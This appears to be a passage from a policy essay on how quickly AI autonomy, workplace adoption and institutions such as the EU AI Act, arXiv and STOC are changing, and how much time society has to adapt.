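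Elsewhere, people have handed over less. In the API sample, 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. This is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none. Eighty per cent of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as a restricted set of permissions. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

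People were less involved in the harder work. They had some part in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says one likely reason is that complex tasks have more steps. Approving every step of a long project could take almost as much time as the agent saves.

### Autonomy in reserve

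Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy its models could handle and the autonomy people allow them. Its evidence includes the smooth growth in the length of the longest runs in Claude Code and a comparison with METR's tests. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of almost five hours in those tests, while even the longest Claude Code runs lasted about 42 minutes.

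That comparison is weaker than it looks, as Anthropic warns, because a time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not Claude. If Claude worked five times as fast, a five-hour task would take it an hour, which is not far from 42 minutes. The median turn lasted only around 45 seconds, but people make many small requests, and a short turn does not mean the user lacked trust.

The company's own staff provide better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Other users could perhaps also get better results with less supervision. But the models also improved in those months, so the size of the overhang remains uncertain.

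An overhang matters because people can use it up much faster than developers can build it. Training a more capable model takes months, but people can let an existing model do more by changing a habit or a single setting, and a software company can change the default for all its customers in one update. Since many firms rely on the same few models, a successful handover at one firm is also evidence that it could work at others. A manager who sees a competitor cut its costs this way can do the same without waiting for the next model.

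So far, people have handed over control gradually. In the February data, nearly every measure of turn length below the longest 1 per cent stayed about the same. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and the newcomers used the agent differently. While a product keeps attracting beginners, its averages can obscure how much freedom experienced users give the agent.

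The June study suggests that people will keep delegating more to AI as they gain experience. When the user was an expert in the subject of the task, the AI took about 12 actions and produced 3,200 words per prompt, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Between October and April, the share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while the share devoted to operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14 to 21 per cent. Mistakes in software that people are already using tend to do more harm than mistakes in a draft, so some of the new delegation is in riskier work.

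### How long human help lasted in chess

Even after machines surpass people at a task, a person and a machine together may still do better than the machine alone, which would be a reason to keep the person involved. Chess is the clearest case. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers had cancelled out much of his advantage in calculation.

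In 2005 an online chess tournament admitted any combination of people and computers. Teams of people and machines did better than the strongest machines alone, and the winners were two American amateurs with three ordinary computers. Kasparov later attributed their success more to a good method of working with the machines than to chess skill or computing power. Teams were still ahead in 2014, when they won 53 games in a similar event and unaided programs won 42. By 2017 an unaided program had won such a tournament. People therefore remained useful for between 17 and 20 years after Deep Blue's victory in 1997. The end date is rough because there were few of these tournaments and the entrants' computers varied in power.

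Human help lost its value in those years because chess programs made fewer mistakes, not because people became worse at chess. A player who can overrule a program sometimes corrects an error and sometimes spoils a good move. Suppose the program errs on one move in ten, and the player corrects 30 per cent of its errors but also spoils 1 per cent of its good moves. In a thousand moves, the player corrects 30 and spoils 9. If a better program errs on only one move in a hundred, the same player corrects 3 and spoils about 10, so the team would do better if the player never intervened.

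Twenty years would give most institutions ample time to adapt, but the period could be much shorter in other work. Its length depends on how quickly the machine's error rate falls, and the abilities that METR measures have recently doubled every few months. The end of the period is also easy to see in chess, because every game has a result. A hospital that never compares doctors' corrections with the software's original advice cannot tell whether its reviewers are helping. It might keep them for years after they start doing harm, or dismiss them while they are still catching serious mistakes.

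Chess players never handed the game itself over to computers. Tournament organisers ban computer help, and spectators still want to watch people play. Similar demand for human involvement may protect human decisions in sport, art and perhaps politics. It will not protect a clerk's decisions at a building firm, because customers don't pay extra to have a person read the firm's invoices.

### When sensible handovers add up

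A firm deciding whether review is worth the cost counts only its own losses from mistakes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that many such decisions, each voluntary and reasonable, could together deprive people of influence over the economy, culture and the state. Their six-step argument requires neither a sudden leap in AI's abilities nor an AI system that seeks power.

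The first step is that these large systems serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees this. Markets reliably supply coffee, but they have also supplied slaves. The second is that the systems serve people as well as they do because people steer them deliberately, by voting, boycotting and striking, and because the systems depend on people's work. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the output of the United States economy, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives rulers a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because no society has ever been without it.

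The third step is that both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces human work. A strike has no force if the employer can do without the strikers, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less need to please its citizens. Much of the argument depends on this step. Oil states are a partial test, since their governments also get much of their income from something other than their citizens' work. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Well-established institutions may therefore survive when citizens lose one source of influence. But Norway still depends on its people for nearly everything except oil revenue, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a state hardly needed them at all.

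The fourth step is that AI will pursue rewards for harmful behavior more effectively where they already exist. A company that earns money from people's attention could use AI to make its products more addictive. The fifth is that the failures reinforce one another. Voters might want the state to protect jobs, but companies that have grown rich through automation can spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, then use the resulting policies to grow richer.

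In the last step, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues describe two versions of this. In the milder one, people may be wealthier than today, perhaps through government payments, while AI systems make most economic decisions. In the more extreme one, AI activity bids up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. The extreme version requires much stronger assumptions, since governments would have to fail to provide for their citizens in an economy with plenty to share.

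Competition drives firms to hand decisions over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI more authority, perhaps until they can no longer compete. They also expect firms to invest less in people as soon as automation looks likely. A building firm that plans to automate its accounts in three years has little reason to train a new clerk now. If the software then disappoints, the firm can't reverse a decision that once looked reversible, because nobody there knows how to do the work.

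If the argument is right, society could pass the lead-time test in every field and still lose control. Auditors might be ready for automated payments and hospitals for automated prescribing years in advance, but neither is responsible for what happens to people's bargaining power when all the fields automate. So far, though, people make most of the planning decisions in the Claude Code data, which come from the field where AI has advanced furthest. The argument's later steps require AI to replace people across most of the economy, which has not happened.

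### Resistance and control

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of this kind leave out opposition. They include feedback that makes the problem worse, as when wealth buys political influence, but not feedback that slows it down, as when workers organise or voters turn against a technology. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

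Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that growing wealth would help companies overcome the resistance. Jedlička's criticism still has merit, because they are describing a political struggle and assuming who wins. Neither paper measures how strong the opposition would be, which could differ between countries.

Resistance would not necessarily make the transition calmer. Jedlička expects that the mere anticipation of very advanced AI could cause an abrupt social upheaval, and compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money, causing it to fail. Fear could lengthen lead time if it led to bans on autonomous systems, but it could also shorten it, for example if a government gave its military AI more freedom because it believed a rival was about to do so.

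Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* gives a more reassuring reason to doubt that competition will strip people of control. It argues that poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes to be good business, and that regulators can add to the cost. Its example is self-driving cars. Waymo tested its cars for years and expanded. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, lost its permit to carry passengers in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, including specifying what it should do and monitoring the results.

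Fines and lawsuits make a firm pay for harm it would otherwise leave to others, which raises D in the earlier condition and makes review more worthwhile. They work best when the harm is quick, visible and easy to trace. Cruise at first failed to disclose that its car had dragged the pedestrian, but regulators found out within weeks, and the car was clearly Cruise's. Fines and lawsuits work poorly for the harms that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, because no court can trace a general loss of workers' bargaining power to one firm's purchase of accounting software. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right about accidents, and Kulveit and colleagues about slower, more diffuse effects.

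Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of control also doesn't require a person to approve each action. It includes audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. Waymo's cars, for example, carry passengers without a driver. Lead time can therefore end even if firms and regulators behave as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, though it may last longer and end more safely. Google began testing its cars in 2009 with a person at the wheel, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public eleven years later, in 2020. Programmers went from accepting suggested code to letting an agent run it in about a quarter of that time.

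## How fast AI spreads through workplaces and public services

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most consequential uses of AI to spread as slowly as self-driving cars have, rather than as quickly as programming agents. They forecast that this will take decades because they think there are limits to how fast people can build products and reorganize work around them. If they are right, slow adoption could by itself give society much of the time it needs to adapt.

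### Three speed limits

Safety is the main limit on how fast AI spreads in hospitals. Epic, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. This was an excellent clue in old records, but it didn't help identify the patients hospitals most needed to find, whose sepsis nobody had noticed yet.

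Mistakes like this are hard to spot in advance in a complex model, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a major reason why organisations stick to simple ones. They had earlier reviewed about 50 kinds of software that help make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. Regulators also slow adoption, for example when they review medical devices, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

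A second limit is how quickly developers can build the products. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of games against itself to become better at chess than any person. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop: better software lets them drive in harder conditions, where they collect data for still better software. But that loop has taken more than two decades, counting the research before Google's tests, because a crash can kill someone, so developers could only move to somewhat harder conditions each round. Office work has a milder version of the problem. Much of what a firm's employees know is not written down, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm, and some firms will not share their data.

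The third limit is how fast organisations can change, as electrification shows. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, and the economic historian Paul David found that electricity then took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned the whole building around the production line. They also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers, and industries could learn how to do this only by experimenting.

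The building firm could easily be disappointed just as the first owners were. If AI reads the invoices in seconds but the manager still approves payments only on Fridays, suppliers won't get their money any sooner.

These cases are good evidence that delays exist, but weaker evidence that AI's delays will last as long. Electrification meant replacing buildings and machinery, whereas most offices already have the computers they need to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's core claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is only that a long chain of causes separates a new capability from its effects on society, which they call almost tautological. Someone can accept that claim and still think the effects will take five years to arrive.

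### Users, hours and output

Claims that AI is spreading unusually fast tend to rely on how many people use it. The share of working hours in which people use it gives a better idea of how much AI has changed work, and measured output shows whether the change has made workers more productive.

The most useful figures come from a quarterly survey of American workers by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that 39.2 per cent of employed adults used generative AI for work in a given week in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share of working hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent.

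AI has spread widely but not deeply. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3 per cent of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them.

The time AI saves is also spread very unevenly. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 20,275 American workers conducted last summer, found that 55 per cent did not use AI regularly for work, while 8 per cent accounted for half of all the hours saved. In information and technology, 74 per cent of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 26 per cent in health care and social assistance, which include many public services.

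A simple formula converts use into productivity:

g = a × s

Narayanan and Kapoor cited an estimate from August 2024 that people used AI in between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. If AI saves 25 per cent of the time in each of those hours, output per hour across the workforce rises by between 0.125 and 0.875 per cent. People now use AI in 6.3 per cent of working hours, which would raise output per hour by about 1.6 per cent at the same rate of saving.

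The survey also measures the saving directly by asking users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*). The savings they report now add up to 2.2 per cent of all working hours. Dividing this by 6.3 per cent gives an s of about 35 per cent, so users think they get as much done in an hour with AI as in an hour and 21 minutes without it.

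The survey's own figure for late 2024, 4.1 per cent of hours, is already above the top of the 2024 range, so comparing these results with that range would exaggerate how much the gain has grown. On a consistent measure, the share of hours saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 per cent in a little under two years, or about a third of a percentage point a year. American output per person has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year over the long run, with large swings around the average, so an extra third of a point is hard to detect.

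So far, economic statistics roughly match this arithmetic. In May 2025 the think tank ITIF noted in *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* that official productivity figures showed no marked effect. A year later the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate AI's dangers, agreed with them about the labour market. He cited average economic growth and American unemployment below 5 per cent. The FRED Blog expects any effect on broader productivity statistics to come in future years.

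The reported time savings could be too high. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, contrasts a "stopwatch view", which times a task with and without AI, with a "ledger view", which follows the work until somebody uses the result. If an employee writes a report in ten minutes instead of an hour but a colleague then spends fifty minutes finding its mistakes, the stopwatch view records a fifty-minute saving even though no time was saved overall. People can also misjudge their own speed. In a trial that Lijo cites, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had helped.

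The estimated time savings may also be too low. The highest answer in Bick and colleagues' survey is "more than 4" hours a week, but Lazer and colleagues found that 9 per cent of workers report saving eight or more, and that these workers account for over half of the total time saved. The hours in which a person uses AI also exclude work that an AI agent does overnight. As people hand over longer tasks, hours of assisted work will become a worse measure of how much work AI does.

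The trend is too short to show how long adoption will take. The share of working hours assisted by AI will reach half in about 35 years if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or in about eight years if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate.

### Scientists and call centres

Scientists are among the heaviest users of AI, so their experience may show what happens when adoption is no longer the main obstacle. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain with records of how people use Google's models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. Those who reported a net time saving put it at almost seven hours a week on average (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026). That is about a sixth of a 40-hour week, several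 times the share for American workers in general.

Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44 per cent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had shifted to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Forty-one per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of that time checking AI's output. Laboratories cannot quickly remove the experimental bottleneck through automation. James Zou, who builds virtual laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that existing systems are mostly limited to automating some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

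The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The study's lead organisation sells AI, but that gives it little reason to exaggerate bottlenecks. The results fit the pattern of electrification well, except in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without waiting for laboratory work.

AI should face fewer obstacles in call centres, where the work is mostly conversation and mistakes are rarely fatal. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found that worldwide employment was 5.3 per cent below its peak of December 2023. Employment was lower than a year earlier at the end of only eight of the 70 quarters the company has measured since 2009. All eight were in the last two years, and the latest fall was the steepest.

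Comparing call centres with other office work helps to separate AI's effect from a general downturn. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other office and administrative employment. Since ChatGPT appeared, call-centre employment has stalled or shrunk while the rest has kept growing. AI is a likely cause, but not the only possible one, because the companies were also cutting costs in other ways.

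In the Philippines, by contrast, the outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who thinks AI is fuelling the expansion. This growth is partly compatible with the global decline, because the Philippine figure includes information technology and other business services as well as call centres, and because the decline began in rich countries, which may have moved some of the work abroad.

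A fall of about 5 per cent in under three years is slow for a job that many people expected AI to eliminate. But it is much faster than electrification, which had hardly affected measured productivity decades after Edison's power station opened. Call centres are therefore better evidence that adoption takes time than that it takes decades.

### Objections to the historical comparison

Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electricity, but AI might adapt itself to the workplace. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' sympathetic review of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, anticipates this objection from believers in rapid change. An agent that can read a firm's emails and operate its existing accounting software would not need the firm to redesign anything. The comparison with electrification would then be much weaker, because redesign was what took the time.

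*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that earlier technology has already sped up much of what computers can speed up, so the steps that remain slow tend to be slow for other reasons, such as regulation. More output may not bring more value either. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write longer filings, the court has more to read and neither client is better off. These limits are a good reason to expect modest economic gains. They give little reason to expect a long period of human review, because the lawyers could let agents write and submit those filings even if the lawsuit ended no sooner.

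Another objection is that a few bold firms could push others to adopt AI faster. Second Thoughts gives the example of Uber, which disregarded taxi laws and outgrew more cautious competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor would point to Uber's self-driving unit, which had a poor safety culture and which the company had to sell. The outcomes seem to have differed because the harm was more visible in the second case. Breaking taxi rules mostly hurt rival drivers, while a self-driving car that hits someone makes the news. Bold firms may therefore speed up adoption in accounting and customer service, but probably not in surgery.

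Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 458* (2026) that society cannot treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as far as he expects. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their forecast never depended on slow technical progress, because most of the limits on adoption are outside the AI system and a better design cannot remove them. People would still have to wait for a clinical trial, for example, even with a more capable model. But some limits do depend on the model. A firm that holds back because software is unreliable will stop holding back once the software is reliable, so faster progress should shorten part of the delay.

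### Where slow adoption gives little protection

Attackers do not have to wait for organisations to change, and they can tolerate far more mistakes than a legitimate business can. Suppose software writes fraudulent emails that fool one recipient in ten thousand. No hospital could use a tool that failed so often, but a thief who sends a million emails finds a hundred victims, and the failures cost almost nothing. A bank trying to stop the payments must test any new detection system, train its staff and avoid blocking honest customers. Slow adoption may therefore delay defenders more than attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor propose building up society's defences instead of relying on restrictions on AI companies.

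AI companies are another exception, since they can adopt their own products almost immediately. Their staff know the models' weaknesses, can automatically test much of the code the models write, and don't need customers' permission to change how they work. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) cites OpenAI's internal measurements, which include faster code contributions and a record number of experiments per active experimenter. Progress in AI depends on a few thousand people at these companies, so it can accelerate while most other workers barely use the technology.

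This exception is the strongest challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. In their September 2025 guide, they maintained that AI developers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if developers achieved it. METR has since found an acceleration at Anthropic that is still some way from self-improvement without people, but "nowhere close" now looks too strong.

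Software updates are the third exception, because they change what existing users have without asking them to adopt anything. Nearly a year after OpenAI released the first of its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide treats this as proof that making a capability available does not mean people will use it. But use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI changed the default by releasing GPT-5, which decided for itself when to think.

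In workplaces, updates could have larger consequences. Before a building firm can use AI to read invoices, it has to connect its accounts, train the clerk and satisfy its auditor. After that, an update that also lets the software make payments needs little further work. The first integration is slow, but it removes many of the obstacles to later changes. The firms that have integrated AI most thoroughly may therefore be the least protected from sudden changes, even if they have the most experience with AI.

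### What slow adoption costs

Waiting to adopt a technology postpones harm, but it can also delay learning about its problems. Epic's internal tests did not reveal how badly its sepsis tool would perform, and hospitals found out by using it. Financial regulators also learned from experience in the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. High-speed automated trading probably played a part, and regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. If firms had adopted automated trading ten years later, regulators would probably have learned this lesson later too.

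The effect on lead time depends on which step is slow. Suppose, with invented dates, that firms everywhere will let software pay invoices alone from 2032, when it becomes reliable enough. A firm that starts using the tool in 2026 has six years of lead time, but one that starts in 2030 has only two. If each needs four years to adapt, the first is ready in 2030 and the second in 2034, two years too late. Adopting the tool slowly left the second firm less time to learn from it before the change.

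The late adopter might need only three years instead of four, because by 2030 auditors and insurers will have seen other firms' mistakes, but it would still be a year short. Both firms would have enough time if they adopted the tool early but waited until 2036 to let it make payments on its own. Delaying delegation lengthens lead time, while delaying adoption shortens it unless delegation is delayed by at least as much.

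People used to get some practice with a technology even while it spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that many people first tried the internet at work or at a friend's house, years before they could afford a computer. When they bought one, slow connections and a lack of websites limited what they could do online, so they learned to use the internet safely as it became more useful. With AI, the latest capabilities are available almost immediately, and slow adoption mostly means that people choose not to use them. Someone who holds off for five years may start with an AI agent without having reviewed the work of an earlier AI tool.

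This makes the unevenness in Lazer and colleagues' survey worrying. Information technology workers get the most practice, and their mistakes are often easy to undo. Most health workers report saving little or no time, and many probably get little practice. Only about a third of workers who use AI had received formal training from their employer. Of those with training, 83 per cent saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67 per cent of those without, though employers may have trained the people whose jobs suited AI best.

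Doctors could gain experience with AI without giving up decisions, and some already do. In a survey by the American Medical Association, many used AI for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes, and about 12 per cent in 2024 used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Doctors learn more about when to trust the software from second opinions, because they have already made their own judgement to compare with its answer. From correcting transcripts, they mainly learn which words the software mishears, which would do little to prepare them to supervise a system that prescribes.

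## How long laws, schools and professions take to adapt

A doctor can start comparing her diagnoses with an AI system's this month, but medical schools, insurers and legislatures will take longer to adapt. Society will need as long as the slowest necessary institution takes to change.

### Five steps

Institutions adapt in roughly five steps. Somebody notices a change, people agree on its cause, and a body with authority chooses a response. Others then carry out the response and correct it if it works badly. When each step must wait for the previous one, the time to adapt is the total time all five take.

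Suppose fraudsters learn to alter invoices in ways that payment software misses (the figures here are invented). A building firm notices after a month, when a supplier asks why it hasn't been paid. The software maker, the bank and the insurer argue for a year over who was at fault. A regulator then takes two years to write a rule requiring banks to match names to account numbers, and banks take another year to install the check. At first the check blocks too many honest payments, which takes six months to fix. The whole process takes 55 months. Halving the regulator's time would save twelve months, compared with one month from detecting the fraud instantly.

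Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar cycle and give three reasons why people who know about a harm may still not act. Others may not share their understanding, the responsible organisations may lack staff or money, and several countries may have to act together. They give the example of smoking, where measures took decades after the dangers were widely understood. They expect AI's harms to be harder to trace than smoking's, because AI often contributes to them indirectly.

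Most of the delay in Britain's adoption of seat belts came at the choosing step. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and by the late 1960s Britain required new cars to have front seat belts. But drivers did not have to wear them until January 1983, about 280 months after Volvo's belt appeared. Several earlier bills had failed, partly because opponents saw compulsion as an attack on personal freedom. Once the law took effect, front-seat use rose from about 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within months.

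People died because of the delay, but the law still fitted the technology, because seat belts worked much the same way in 1983 as in 1959. An AI law that took as long would apply to systems very different from the ones that prompted it.

### Acting too early or too late

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. In 1910, for example, planners could have designed cities differently, but few foresaw what mass car ownership would do.

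Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about acting too early, at least when the feared harm is a catastrophe caused by far more advanced AI. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed their work for Jotwell in June 2026, explains that they think a safety law written now would address the wrong risks. They compare writing one to trying to predict electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Their argument does not apply to existing harms, such as deepfakes.

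Ohm finds this argument largely persuasive but thinks it gives too little attention to power. A small number of investors profit from AI, and he wants governments to address that now. His concern is the other half of Collingridge's dilemma. If lawmakers wait until they understand the harm, the companies they need to regulate may have become rich enough to stop them.

Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct. This suits AI well because a government can then act on incomplete knowledge without having to be right the first time. Correcting a decision quickly then matters as much as making the first one quickly.

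### Sixty-three months to enforcement

The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented attempt to regulate AI as a whole. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021.

| Date | Stage | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments agree on the main terms | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses start to apply | 45 |
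| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models start to apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, due in August 2026, start to apply | 79 |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into products, due in August 2027, start to apply | 87 |

The Act shows both halves of the dilemma. The 2021 draft contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different jobs. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and lawmakers had to fit such rules into a text designed around particular uses. Waiting for ChatGPT would have given them a better first draft but probably a later law. The duties for these models began 32 months after ChatGPT appeared, and enforcement began after 44 months.

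High-risk systems include software that analyses CVs, marks school exams or assesses loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The Act requires their makers to manage risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight. The EU had chosen this response by 2024 but then lost time carrying it out. The European Commission, which proposed the delay, said the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late.

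The postponement went through quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026 (the new dates come from the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules it postponed would have applied, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), calls the changes the first formal amendments to the Act since its adoption.

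The amendment took eight months and the original rules took 39, but changing a date is easier than writing the rules, and a fixed deadline left lawmakers little choice but to act quickly. Still, the amendment also added a ban, effective December 2026, on AI systems that generate nude images of real people. The EU can evidently add a narrow rule within about a year when lawmakers largely agree.

The Act also allows some corrections without a new law. The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and can change it, and it can move the threshold above which it presumes a general-purpose model to be especially risky. But the high-risk rules cover systems already on the market only if their makers later modify them significantly, so a delay probably leaves more systems outside the rules.

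An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants could easily reach the end of its lead time before the high-risk rules begin. If it lets the software reject people on its own from January 2027, it can do so for nearly a year before those rules apply. EU data-protection law already restricts fully automated decisions of this kind, which gives applicants some protection in the meantime, but that law does not replace the tests and records that the high-risk rules will require.

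The Commission used its enforcement powers within weeks of getting them. By 9 September it had asked several developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Examining the answers may take longer. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, has 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

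### Rules that took days

Some institutions respond far faster. Researchers post papers on arXiv, a free online server, before journal review, and volunteer moderators check the submissions. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, effective immediately. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reported that submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the latest month's papers had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. AI tools had helped remove the practical limit on how fast people could write papers.

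Submissions to arXiv rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate grew by only about 1 per cent, compared with an average of nearly 3 per cent a month over the previous two years. The slowdown could be an early effect of the cap, but one month is too little to distinguish this from ordinary variation. arXiv called the cap a stopgap to gain time for better moderation, and it may still achieve that even though the total has not fallen.

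The cap has a limited effect partly because it applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its co-authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expects large collaborations to share out the submissions. Five co-authors can still post ten papers a month. The scientist Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to how much time volunteer moderators have. Researchers who use AI to do good work faster now have to wait along with those who use it to produce filler.

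STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed more of its rules at once. Its organisers worried that authors could now use AI to solve important problems without understanding the solutions or being able to answer questions about them. For the 2027 conference, STOC limits each author to five papers, publishes all submissions with their authors' names, and lets authors and reviewers use AI if they disclose it. Every paper also needs a video in which an author explains the work. STOC treats a paper without one as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

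The two previous conferences had received about 800 submissions each. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665, which is above the expected range, although the number might have been even higher without the rules. Submissions to another conference, ICLR, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. STOC's decisions in February 2027 and the authors' presentations in June will make it clearer whether the videos help reviewers identify authors who don't understand their papers.

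Both institutions could act fast because they skipped or shortened most of the five steps. They saw the change in their own submission counts, so no one had to report it. A small group then had the authority to choose. At STOC, a committee of 99 researchers voted and a steering committee approved the result. Carrying out the rules mostly meant changing a submission form. The organisers also called the rules experiments, so they did not have to settle every disagreement first.

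An annual conference can also correct its mistakes every year. FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text from papers for its 2026 meeting. For 2027 it allows such text if authors disclose it and take full responsibility (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, 2026). FOCS, a sister conference of STOC, is moving more cautiously. After a discussion at its November meeting, *FOCS community survey*, by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, is collecting opinions until 4 January 2027 before anyone decides on changes.

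A legislature cannot simply copy this, because a company that breaks the AI Act can face a large fine and is entitled to clear rules and an appeal, while a researcher whose paper arXiv refuses can post it elsewhere. But a regulator could borrow the experimental approach for narrow rules, such as reporting requirements, where a mistake would do little harm. Even the fast institutions did not act early, since arXiv's submissions had already doubled by the time it responded.

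### Schools and universities

Students can respond to AI faster than the institutions that teach them. In autumn 2026, undergraduate enrolment in American computing programmes fell more than 12 per cent, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures that Business Standard reported in October. Over two years, these programmes lost 18 per cent of their undergraduates and 27 per cent of their graduate students. Press coverage links the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs, though other causes, such as visa policy, may have contributed to the graduate decline.

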